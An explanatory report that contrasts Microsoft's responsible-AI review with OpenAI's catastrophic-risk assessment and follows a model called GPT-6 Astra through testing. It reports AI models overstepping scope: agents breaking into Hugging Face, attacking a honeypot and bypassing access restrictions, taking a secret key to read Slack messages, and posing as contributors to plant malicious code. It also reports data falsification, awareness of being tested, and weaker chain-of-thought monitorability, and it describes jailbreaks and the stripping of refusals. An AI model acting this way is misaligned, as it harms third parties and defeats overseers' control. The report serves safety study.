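# Responsible-AI review and catastrophic-risk assessment as separate safety functions in AI companies

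## Two kinds of safety work in AI companies

Companies that develop or sell AI do two kinds of safety work, which outsiders easily mistake for one. Responsible-AI review checks an AI product or use against rules on fairness, privacy, transparency, reliability and harm to the people affected. Catastrophic-risk assessment examines whether a model could contribute to mass casualties, large-scale destruction or loss of human control, and whether safeguards are sufficient. A model is the trained program, and a product is what a company builds around it, such as a chatbot or a search tool.

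Responsible-AI review developed at the incumbents (large technology companies that predate generative AI), mainly Microsoft and Amazon. Catastrophic-risk assessment developed at the laboratories, mainly OpenAI and Anthropic, whose primary business is building frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time). Incumbents and laboratories now each do some of both.

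### Where responsible-AI review came from

Microsoft's programme has the fullest public record. The *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (Microsoft, 2026) traces it to the company's commitments on human rights. Microsoft commissioned a human rights impact assessment of AI in 2018 and wrote the first version of its Responsible AI Standard, a rulebook for its product teams, in 2019. Microsoft (2022) released the second version to the public, explaining that laws and norms had not kept pace with the technology.

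The concerns of a large company's compliance staff show all through that document. Its privacy goal is a single sentence that refers teams to the Privacy Standard Microsoft already had, and the goals for security and accessibility work the same way. Fairness fills eight of the 27 pages. Teams must check whether a system works equally well for different demographic groups, whether it demeans or stereotypes any of them, and whether it shares out resources unevenly in finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare, much the same fields that discrimination law covers in many countries. (Amazon sorts similar ground into eight responsible-AI dimensions.)

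Other requirements resemble the practices of a manufacturer that expects to be held liable for defects. Teams list predictable failures, tell customers which uses the evidence does not support, and keep a plan for withdrawing the system. The link to product liability is an inference from the text. Microsoft itself points to human rights. It credits its way of listing the people a system affects to Value Sensitive Design, a method for bringing human values into technical design that Batya Friedman and David Hendry set out in a 2019 book.

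### Where catastrophic-risk assessment came from

The second function, catastrophic-risk assessment, was set up to prepare for models that did not exist yet. In late 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frontier safety frameworks, policies that name dangerous capabilities, set thresholds for them and commit the company to particular steps when a model reaches one. In its first version, OpenAI planned to test for "any possible worst-case scenarios" and to keep looking for "unknown unknowns". As late as April 2025, OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity.

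*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives the industry's reasons for not extending the ordinary review. The paper comes from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It argues that conventional risk management may not be adequate for a risk with four features: the model adds danger beyond what existing tools already allow, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to that harm, and it could arrive at once or prove irreversible. Its methods come from fields that already treat some risks separately, including nuclear energy and national security.

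The threshold for catastrophic harm varies widely. OpenAI sets it at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's frontier AI law sets it at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than one billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. METR, a research organisation that studies what frontier models can do, quotes the law in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

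### The terms that assessors use

A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, or at which the company may not release it. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. It says a model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, so safeguards must be ready before release. A model at Critical could open new routes, so safeguards must be ready while the company is still developing it. In biology and chemistry, for example, a model reaches High when it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. In September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed a model at Critical for cybersecurity for the first time. These levels may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting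 the framework.

Assessors find out whether a model has reached a threshold by running dangerous-capability evaluations, which test the most it can do in a harmful domain such as weapons or cyberattack. The hard part is elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) to bring out a model's full ability, so that a low score reflects inability and not refusal. To test whether a model can break into a server, for example, testers might train away its refusals, connect it to hacking software and set several copies to work together. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) adds that testers should allow for the resources real attackers would have. OpenAI also considers sandbagging, where a model performs differently in a test than it would in real conditions. If testers cannot overcome it, they may have to assume a cautious upper bound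 on what the model can do.

Uplift is how much better a person performs a harmful task with the model than with other available means. If 5 in 100 novices complete a dangerous laboratory task with a search engine and 15 in 100 complete it with the model, the uplift is ten percentage points. If 14 in 100 can already complete it with a free rival model, the uplift over that rival is one point.

Companies measure the risk a model adds against different baselines. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry uses the tools of 2021, while Microsoft counts everything currently available, including models that anyone can download. Microsoft's baseline better reflects an attacker's real situation, but Frontier Model Forum staff warn that it permits "risk creep", in which each model adds a little risk to the one before and the total rises although no single release looks serious.

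A safeguards evaluation tests whether refusals, filters and monitoring stop people from using a model's dangerous capabilities. In one example from METR's comparison, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, requires that a model answer fewer than one in twenty restricted biology and chemistry queries before release. Passing shows that the refusals work on those queries, but the model may still have the dangerous knowledge. OpenAI (2025) therefore described scoring each risk twice, before and after safety measures.

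An alignment assessment tests the model's own conduct, such as whether it deceives people, exceeds its instructions or resists correction, even without a malicious user. xAI compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie, and requires a dishonesty rate below 50% for release. Alignment assessment is the newest and least settled part of the work. Microsoft, for example, tracks loss of control as a capability but has not yet set risk levels for it.

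### The two functions side by side

The table shows the typical form of each function. It draws mostly on Microsoft's 2022 Standard for the first and OpenAI's framework for the second. Product red-teaming, in the third row, is adversarial testing of a product for harmful output, bias, security flaws and misuse.

| | Responsible-AI review | Catastrophic-risk assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What staff examine | A product or use in its setting | A model, whichever products it ends up in |
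| Question | How does it treat people in this setting? | What is the most it could do, or help someone do? |
| Method | Impact assessment, measurement by demographic group, product red-teaming | Threat modelling, dangerous-capability evaluation, safeguards evaluation, alignment assessment |
| Kind of evidence | Error rates, gaps between groups, studies with users | Scores on harmful tasks after elicitation, expert judgement, attempts to defeat safeguards |
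| Moment of decision | Before development starts, before each new release stage, then at least yearly | During development and before release, and again when abilities change |
| Who decides | Reviewers for the product; a central office in sensitive cases | Senior executives, on the advice of an internal safety group |
| What counts as failure | The product treats people unfairly or unsafely, or misses its release criteria | Testers miss a dangerous ability, or the company releases it behind weak safeguards |

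Most of these differences follow from the first row. A product has intended uses, and a team filling in Microsoft's impact assessment template lists, for each one, who has a stake in it and what they stand to gain or lose. A frontier model has no set list of uses. Assessors therefore use threat modelling, in which they start from a disaster, such as an attack on a power grid, and work back to the tasks a model would have to perform for the attacker. They also assume an adversary. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts this with aviation, where risk management deals mainly with unintentional failure.

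The two functions review systems at different times because they address different harms. If a system turns out to serve one group badly, the company can withdraw it, retrain it and release it again, and Microsoft's 2022 Standard requires a plan for doing so. A review process that learns from complaints and usage data suits harms that build up over months. A pathogen can't be withdrawn, and safeguards against an event that may happen once, without warning, have to be in place beforehand. This is probably the best argument for a separate function, and it also explains why the newer checks start so early. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by the company's own employees, and another before public release.

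The two functions overlap at some companies. METR found that two of the twelve companies with frontier safety policies, Cohere and NVIDIA, list unlawful discrimination among the risks those policies cover. Microsoft has rebuilt its Responsible AI Standard so that frontier models are one scenario within it, and its Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to the frontier framework. In a filing under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a scheme for companies to report on their AI governance, Microsoft describes sensitive uses and frontier risk levels together. The same people may therefore do both jobs, but they answer different questions in each, using different evidence. Some companies also have a third function, a threat intelligence team that looks for real attackers among the users of a deployed model.

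### One product, two sets of questions

A hypothetical software firm sells a hiring assistant that runs on a frontier model. The assistant reads applications, ranks the candidates, writes to them and books interviews.

Responsible-AI reviewers would start with the ranking. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the assistant shortlists 300 men and 240 women, a gap of six percentage points. Microsoft's Standard would have required the team to set a maximum gap in advance. If that maximum was three points, the team would now have to rework the system to shrink the gap, record any factors that justify whatever difference remains, and publish that difference for customers.

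The reviewers would also ask whether recruiters can tell how to read a ranking and can override it, and whether the design discourages them from trusting it too much. They would ask whether candidates know that a machine is writing to them, and what happens to their personal data. Hiring decisions also affect people's life opportunities, which is one of the triggers for a closer review at Microsoft.

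Catastrophic-risk assessors would take almost no interest in hiring and would ask instead for the underlying model. They would try to strip out its refusals and find out whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon, or discover and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software. If it could, they would check whether someone could get around the safeguards by typing a request into the application form, where the firm expects a CV, and get an answer that the model's public chatbot would refuse. Because the assistant can send messages and act on a calendar, they would also test whether it stays within its instructions when nobody is watching and whether it hides its mistakes.

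The results of a responsible-AI review don't predict those of a catastrophic-risk assessment, or vice versa. A model that shortlists men and women at identical rates could still be able to design a nerve agent, and a much weaker model with almost no dangerous knowledge could reject every job applicant over fifty.

### What the definitions leave open

A hypothetical product can show that the two functions' questions differ, but not how reviewers work in a real company, where they may look further than their forms require. For example, Microsoft's triggers for closer review include significant physical injury, which a determined reviewer could interpret broadly enough to come close to covering mass harm. Showing whether either function covers the other's risks in practice would require evidence of what reviewers caught and missed in particular releases.

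Microsoft had a Responsible AI Standard from 2019, four years before the first frontier safety framework, and its staff were used to doing reviews. Yet it published its own framework only in February 2025, the same month as Amazon and more than a year after Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon may have thought that their existing review was enough. They may equally have seen little need for thresholds while the most capable models they sold came from other companies.

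That second possibility leads to the split arrangement, in which one company develops a model and another sells it or builds products on it. The hiring assistant is an example if a laboratory trained the model, a cloud company offers it to customers and the software firm wrote only the part that recruiters see. To the cloud company this is a third-party model, obtained from another developer, rather than a first-party model, which it would have developed itself. It may be unclear which of the three companies assesses catastrophic risk. The laboratory can test the model but may never see the application form. The software firm knows the form but cannot test for weapons knowledge, and the cloud company could reasonably assume that one of the others has done the assessment.

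## How Microsoft reviews sensitive uses of AI

Microsoft's existing review could have covered catastrophic risk only if it led reviewers to ask about that risk. This section follows Smart Impression, a feature for radiologists, through the review process. A radiologist records what a scan shows, and a language model drafts the "impression", the summary that other doctors act on. Microsoft has described how its central reviewers handled the feature, and the Responsible AI Standard sets out the earlier steps.

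### The Standard and the impact assessment

The 2022 Standard has 17 goals under six principles: accountability, transparency, fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, and inclusiveness. Microsoft applies nine of the goals to every AI system, and whether the others apply depends on the product. For example, the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI covers systems that imitate human conversation or produce realistic images, audio or video.

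For most goals, the team defines good performance in advance, writes down pass marks (which Microsoft calls Responsible Release Criteria), runs its tests and records the results. Missing a pass mark does not automatically stop a release. For several goals, the team can agree with its reviewers on a plan to manage the gap until the team closes it.

The team first fills in an impact assessment template while it is still defining the product, and its reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts. For each intended use, the team explains how the system will solve the problem and predicts how it might fail. With a tool like Smart Impression, the obvious failures are drafts that mention something the radiologist never found or leave out something important.

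### What makes a use sensitive

The template also asks whether the project falls into either of two categories. The first is Restricted Uses, which have specific limits on development or deployment. The Office of Responsible AI, Microsoft's central governance team, decides which uses belong on that list. After the European Union's AI Act banned practices such as social scoring, Microsoft added restricted uses to match, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*.

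The second category is Sensitive Uses. A project belongs there if it meets any one of three criteria, which Microsoft words as follows:

- "A consequential impact on an individual's legal status or life opportunities". Microsoft's example is a system that prioritises access to healthcare.
- "Significant physical or psychological injury". The example is a safety alert system in an industrial workplace.
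- A potential to "restrict, infringe upon, or undermine the ability to realize an individual's human rights". The example is computer vision in public spaces that could restrict the right to assemble.

Teams must consider "foreseeable use or misuse", so a product can qualify as a sensitive use because of how someone might misuse it. Microsoft treats generative AI that supports healthcare decisions as a sensitive use, so Smart Impression went to the central reviewers. Health projects often meet both of the first two criteria.

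The product team makes the first judgement about whether a use is sensitive. It answers the template's questions, reports any sensitive use to the Office of Responsible AI, and checks the product against the definitions again at least once a year.

### Who reviews a case, and what they can require

Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes an older version of the process, in which an employee entered the case in a central intake tool. A Responsible AI Champ, an employee with a responsible-AI role inside a business division, then gathered the facts and looked for past cases that settled the question. Only cases that had no precedent or needed more expertise went to a working group of Aether, Microsoft's internal committee on AI ethics.

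By 2024 a Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team was handling the cases. Microsoft says the team's members have backgrounds in engineering, cybersecurity, product management, public policy, international relations, user research, data science, social science and law. A Sensitive Uses Panel adds specialists in human rights, social science, privacy and security, but neither list includes biology or chemistry.

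The review ends with requirements that often go beyond the Standard. For Smart Impression, practising radiologists helped check the drafts in each release cycle for errors such as a finding with no basis in the report or a missing anatomical location. The feature is off by default. Radiologists who switch it on see a warning that the text needs checking, and the draft cannot enter the patient's record until the radiologist signs it off. Microsoft first released the feature to a small group as a private preview.

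The conditions vary with the product. Copilot Voice, the spoken version of Microsoft's chatbot, went through the same review in 2024. The reviewers arranged for red teams to attack both the finished product and GPT-4o, the OpenAI model underneath it, with and without extra safeguards. One worry was that the system might imitate a real person's voice, so the product team added a mechanism that blocks any speech that differs too much from the available voices.

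Reviewers can also reject a proposed use. Microsoft does not let its staff deploy an outside application for a restricted use. If a product cannot meet its release criteria for a sensitive use with special quality requirements, the Office of Responsible AI decides what happens next. It is unclear how often the office refuses, because Microsoft breaks its cases down by type and industry but not by outcome.

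### The check before release, and the numbers

Generative AI products also go through a central check before release, whether or not their use has been labeled sensitive. Experts from across the company review the team's plan for managing risks and add requirements. To handle the volume, Microsoft now asks staff a few factual questions about each project and automatically assigns requirements based on the answers.

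Microsoft handled more than 1,300 sensitive-use cases in 2024 and nearly 2,500 between July 2025 and June 2026, or about ten every working day in the later period. At that rate, Microsoft has to rely mostly on the standard questions to sort cases, and a project that looks routine on paper probably gets a routine check.

Microsoft has processed over 1,900 sensitive-use reviews since 2019, more than 450 of them in the year to June 2026. Generative AI accounted for nearly 70% of the cases in 2023, according to Maginative's *Microsoft Releases First Annual Responsible AI Transparency Report*, and for 77% in 2024. For the latest year, Microsoft instead reported that more than 30% of cases involved agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps using other software) or similarly autonomous systems. Nearly 30% involved custom systems for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were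 in healthcare and life sciences.

### The 2022 decision on facial analysis

The best-documented decision under the Standard concerns Azure Face, a cloud service that analyses pictures of faces. In June 2022 Microsoft withdrew the features that inferred emotional state, gender, age and details such as smile, facial hair and makeup. It kept facial recognition, which identifies people, but required approval to use it.

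Hill (2022) reported in *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for ‘Responsible A.I.’* that activists and academics had argued for years that software like the withdrawn features could be biased, unreliable or invasive, and that companies should not sell it. Biometric Update's *Microsoft restricts facial recognition services, sunsets facial analysis* gives bias and inaccuracy as the company's reasons for withdrawing the features.

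The Standard turned that criticism into a test. Its fitness-for-purpose goal requires a team to document how well a model's inputs and outputs represent the concept they are meant to capture. An emotion detector takes in a picture of a face and outputs a label such as "angry", but the concept is what the person feels. If a face is poor evidence of a feeling, reading faces more accurately doesn't solve the problem. When the evidence doesn't support an intended use, the team must stop offering that use, fix the problem or discontinue the system. Microsoft (2022) applied the same reasoning beyond faces and decided to examine carefully any AI system claimed to infer emotions.

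Facial recognition raised a different problem because it can be accurate and still do harm, depending on who uses it and where. Microsoft therefore required new customers to apply for access and gave existing customers a year to obtain approval. Sarah Bird, who managed the product group for Azure AI, called this "an additional layer of scrutiny" in a post quoted by Fortune (2022). Bird also saw value in the withdrawn features for controlled accessibility uses, according to Silicon Republic's *Microsoft restricts facial recognition tech in push for ‘responsible AI’*.

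Annette Zimmermann, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, did not accept the company's explanation. She told VentureBeat that Microsoft was probably dropping the emotion-detection features because it might have no control over how customers used them. But Microsoft had the same problem with facial recognition and responded by vetting customers. Lack of control can explain why it acted on both, but doubt about whether emotion detection works at all better explains why it withdrew that and kept facial recognition.

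The outcome depended on whether the product worked as claimed and on who would use it for what purpose. The reviewers did not need to know the full capabilities of the underlying model.

### The 2026 rules for agents

Agents made this approach harder to sustain. Microsoft explains that in traditional machine learning, assessors looked mainly at a single model, its training data and a defined use. An agent's risks depend more on which tools it can use, its permissions, what it remembers and how its actions combine.

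Microsoft therefore rebuilt the Standard in 2025 and 2026, with more than 80 employees from over 30 teams contributing. Separate requirements now cover models, the platforms on which customers build, and finished applications. A new Deployer Chapter covers outside applications that Microsoft uses for its own staff or on its websites and products. Core requirements apply to everything in a layer, with extra ones for particular scenarios, such as agents, frontier models or chatbots that form emotional ties with users.

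Teams now check agents for threats that the 2022 Standard did not mention: misuse of tools, agents gaining permissions they should not have, interference between agents, and memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information that the agent later relies on. *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise* (Lagonsin, 2026) notes a greater emphasis on agent identities, tool permissions and monitoring of actions. *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that some of the strictest measures now apply to systems with significant cyber uses, and that Microsoft wants continuous oversight instead of a single review before release.

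Microsoft put Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, through a sensitive-use review under the new approach. The agent must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. It can access only the data that the user can access. It refuses requests to evaluate an individual employee's performance, and it flags suspected prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document or web page. Microsoft offered it to a limited group in March 2026 and released it generally in June.

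Microsoft says Cowork qualified for that review because of its agentic capabilities, which none of the three criteria mentions. Reviewers had started to treat a system's capabilities as grounds for a closer look, whatever its stated purpose. But the main risks they identified were attempts to bypass safeguards, prompt injection, harmful content and inaccuracy. These did not include loss of control, which Microsoft tracks under its Frontier Governance Framework.

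### What the criteria could catch

A model that could help someone make a weapon might qualify for sensitive-use review under the injury criterion, since "foreseeable use or misuse" is broad enough to include an attacker's. The human rights criterion might also apply if a reviewer counted the right to life. Neither criterion distinguishes between one injury and ten thousand, so a faulty workplace alarm and a model that could help someone make a pathogen would go to the same reviewers.

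Reviewers have come closest to catastrophic-risk assessment in cases involving scientific research. These cases increased in 2024, the year Microsoft developed MatterGen, a generative tool for discovering new materials. Microsoft says that because such research has many possible applications, reviewers usually build a detailed threat model and use it to design safeguards for the research and the release.

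The risks reviewers look for still depend heavily on the product they are reviewing. Suppose three teams build on a model that could help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen. The first makes a radiology tool, the second a meeting summariser and the third a protein design tool for biologists. The radiology tool gets a sensitive-use review, which concentrates on whether its drafts match the findings. The summariser probably meets none of the criteria for that review and gets the ordinary pre-release check. The protein tool gets a threat model, and its reviewers might well discover the danger. All three products carry the same danger, but only the protein team has an obvious reason to look for it, and an attacker could use the summariser instead.

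A reviewer could ask about pathogens in all three cases, but the 2022 Standard gives little reason to. It has teams measure error rates for the uses they have declared. It mentions red-teaming once, as a recommended way to find output that demeans or stereotypes people, though Microsoft now red-teams far more widely. The Standard does not require teams to remove a model's refusals and test what it can do without them.

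The remedies also depend on the customer's cooperation. If a team discovers a new use that its product cannot support safely, it lists that use as unsupported in the documentation. A hospital would probably follow that guidance, but someone trying to make a weapon would not. A plan for managing a gap is unsuitable for a risk that needs safeguards in place beforehand.

Microsoft's published case studies are consistent with this. They cover Smart Impression, Copilot Voice, Copilot Cowork and Copilot Health, a service that answers medical questions, and the risks Microsoft names in them do not include weapons or mass casualties. Microsoft chose these four cases itself, so they are weak evidence about the other 1,900, but they show what it regards as a good review.

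Events after release give a stronger reason to doubt that declared uses are enough. Every AI incident that Microsoft recorded in 2024 involved people deliberately trying to bypass security or misuse a product. None came from a malfunction or ordinary use, perhaps partly because the reviews concentrate on preventing such failures. In 2025 outside researchers and others sent over 11,000 reports to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates security problems, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks were among the most frequent subjects. Those reports are evidence that people test the products for dangerous help, but not that any product gave it.

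Microsoft does not claim that its sensitive-use criteria cover dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists these as capabilities to track in powerful models, and lists restricted, sensitive and unsupported uses as categories for AI systems. The rebuilt Standard requires teams developing frontier models to meet the expectations of the Frontier Governance Framework, so the risk of mass harm is assessed in a separate test of the model.

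### What a test of the model would miss

One advantage of the older process is that every AI system at Microsoft needs an impact assessment, including weak models that no frontier safety framework would cover.

Reviewers also see how people use a product. The Copilot Health team realised that users often leave out important details. Someone might ask about a sore calf without mentioning a recent long-haul flight, which could change the advice. A model that answers complete questions perfectly might still mislead that user, so the team designed the service to ask follow-up questions. More than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, evaluated the service.

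Other failures come from how a model interacts with the software around it. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without the access appearing in a customer's main audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security records, found no evidence of harm to customers, and fixed the fault. Testing the model alone would not have revealed the fault, and Microsoft's own process seems to have missed it too, since outsiders reported it.

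The setting also affects catastrophic risk. How much damage an agent could do depends partly on its permissions, which the product team chooses. Filters also vary by product, so a cloud customer may run a model behind weaker filters than those the laboratory used in testing. Microsoft lets only approved customers fully configure the content filters in its Azure OpenAI Service, a restriction similar to the one it placed on facial recognition in 2022.

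## How OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra before release

Microsoft's reviewers start from declared uses, while OpenAI's assessors test each new model for a short list of dangerous abilities. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model to reach the highest level in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI published detailed results in a system card, the document a developer issues with a model to describe its testing.

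### What the Preparedness Framework tracks

The Preparedness Framework sorts dangers into two lists. The Tracked Categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to do research that produces better models. OpenAI applies its High and Critical levels to these. The Decoder reports that the Research Categories cover dangers OpenAI does not yet understand well or cannot measure. They include sandbagging, the bypassing of safety mechanisms, and autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps running without human help.

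OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025, saying it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. Under the first version, a model reached Critical if it could produce content so persuasive that almost anyone would act on it. The blogger thezvi was unconvinced by the change, arguing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society may have to respond to persuasive AI but that this does not relieve OpenAI of responsibility. Some other team needs to look for dangers that fall outside the definition.

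The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, reviews the evidence on each model and can recommend release or ask for more tests or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership, which is also responsible for the company's sales, makes the decision and may reject the group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, noted that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to a model at the Critical level. OpenAI needed a specified response in August 2026.

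### From "cannot rule out" to release

A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

In early August, internal tests showed a large improvement in Astra's coding and cyber abilities. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI had not yet shown that Astra met this threshold, but as a precaution it slowed the model's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

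OpenAI had already paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. OpenAI used the two-week pause to improve isolation and monitoring. According to the company, Astra did not take part in the break-in, but Fortune (2026) reported that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both the break-in and Astra's test results as reasons for stronger safeguards throughout training. The company held back some larger runs for future versions of Astra for more than two weeks, and restarted a large one on 28 August.

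OpenAI also tightened controls on its own use of the model. It encrypted the saved copies of Astra and limited access to them. A system monitored all work in which Astra used tools and alerted staff who could stop it. Astra had to pass alignment tests before any internal use, and OpenAI restricted that use for a period before making the model more widely available to employees as a coding agent.

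On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and two days later began releasing it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. OpenAI planned to widen that access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted people who defend computer systems.

### What the capability tests found

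One of the first cyber results was unreliable because Astra's training data probably included some of the answers. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, into a working attack. Astra scored 100% on the benchmark's 41 flaws. In one case, though, it failed with the flaw that the test supplied and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled.

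OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a second set, which the company built from flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. Astra's best success rate on this set was 31.5%, still far above GPT-5.6 Sol's. During the tests, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

The most direct evidence came from laboratory attacks on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and some standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 subagents (helper agents working in parallel). The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack, and 12 hours later it worked against the official release. Astra also attacked the core of an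 operating system and within 12 hours turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved none of the seven challenges that Irregular rates as elite, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

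The Critical definition refers to "many" hardened systems, while OpenAI's supervised attacks covered one browser and one operating system, so Astra arguably falls short of the definition as written. However, OpenAI notes that its tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. Wrongly labelling a model Critical would also do much less harm than wrongly labelling it High, since the first error loses OpenAI time and sales and the second could give attackers a new weapon.

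Astra's refusals made its biology capabilities harder to measure. OpenAI uses four tests of laboratory troubleshooting to judge whether a model could help a novice make a known biological threat. One has 60 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that people usually pick up only through hands-on work. Astra got 38 right (63%), well below the expert mark of 80%, but it refused or avoided another 16. OpenAI counts those as correct in case the model knew the answers, which raised the score to 54 (90%). Astra passed the mark on three of the four tests, two of them without this adjustment, and OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution.

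A model reaches the Critical level in biology if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat or complete the whole process without human help. OpenAI tested for this with four prediction tasks, most of them using unpublished laboratory data, and ran them on a version of Astra that does not refuse requests. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four. The thresholds are rough, since OpenAI set most of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts and calls them preliminary. OpenAI also retired an older test after finding that some early versions of the model could infer part of the answer from a label in the test software.

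Astra stayed below High for self-improvement, although it solved 32 of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix.

### The safeguards and their limits

OpenAI's safeguards have to cover people who misuse Astra for cyberattacks and also attacks that Astra might start by itself.

The first defence against misuse is refusal training. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate programs scan conversations and block dangerous answers, and some monitor the model's internal activity to catch harmful text before the user sees it. OpenAI gives accounts that look risky a version of Astra that refuses more, and it can suspend those accounts.

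These restrictions also obstruct legitimate security work, so OpenAI loosens them for vetted users. Under the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to show that a flaw is exploitable, and 92% when users had Daybreak Blue access. Even with that access, it fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests.

Four private firms then tried to defeat the safeguards. They had more information than an ordinary user, including which layer had blocked them. None found a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's protections) that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated attackers, which also had access to Astra's private reasoning and the safeguard rules, found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with attacks, and the company added defences against them.

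SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse. Astra gave some kind of answer to the rest, though SecureBio has noted that such answers vary in how risky they are.

To oversee Astra's own conduct, OpenAI added a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions and can pause a task. The monitor runs alongside the model, so Astra could do something harmful before the monitor pauses the task. The monitor also does not cover every interface through which developers use Astra.

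### The alignment assessment

The Hugging Face break-in influenced OpenAI's alignment tests. The company took the hardest tasks from the cyber test that its agents had been running and added a honeypot. This was a second copy of the prize, placed in a surrounding system that the model had no permission to attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. Another test gave the models office work in which they ran into a warning or an access restriction. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

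Tests designed to tempt a model into misbehaving may not resemble ordinary work, so OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued the tasks from the same point in a simulated workspace. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. In one flagged case, a user had asked why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

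The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, got a less reassuring result. It simulated difficult cyber challenges in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects, inventing identities and making useful contributions to win trust before trying to slip in malicious code. Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out.

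On 28 September UK AISI reported that Astra does this more often than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI had concluded that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. Both could be right, because Astra may respect clear barriers more reliably than its predecessor but overstep more often when its instructions are incomplete. That would fit the fall from 60 cases to 2.

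Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that in 41.1% of runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be taking a test. In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo had only three days, and it concluded that the low rates it measured are weak evidence about whether Astra is aligned. UK AISI's result is similarly uncertain, because Astra may have attacked only when it correctly judged that the targets were fake.

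### The loss of monitorability

Monitorability is how well a monitoring system can detect a model's misconduct. At OpenAI, it depends partly on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it writes less of this reasoning, relies on it less, and can control it better.

UK AISI estimated that Astra, without writing any reasoning, can solve 30.9-minute mathematics problems half the time, compared with 3.6-minute problems for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested how well models can control their reasoning by asking them to follow odd rules in it, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. In reasoning of moderate length, Astra followed the rules 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%.

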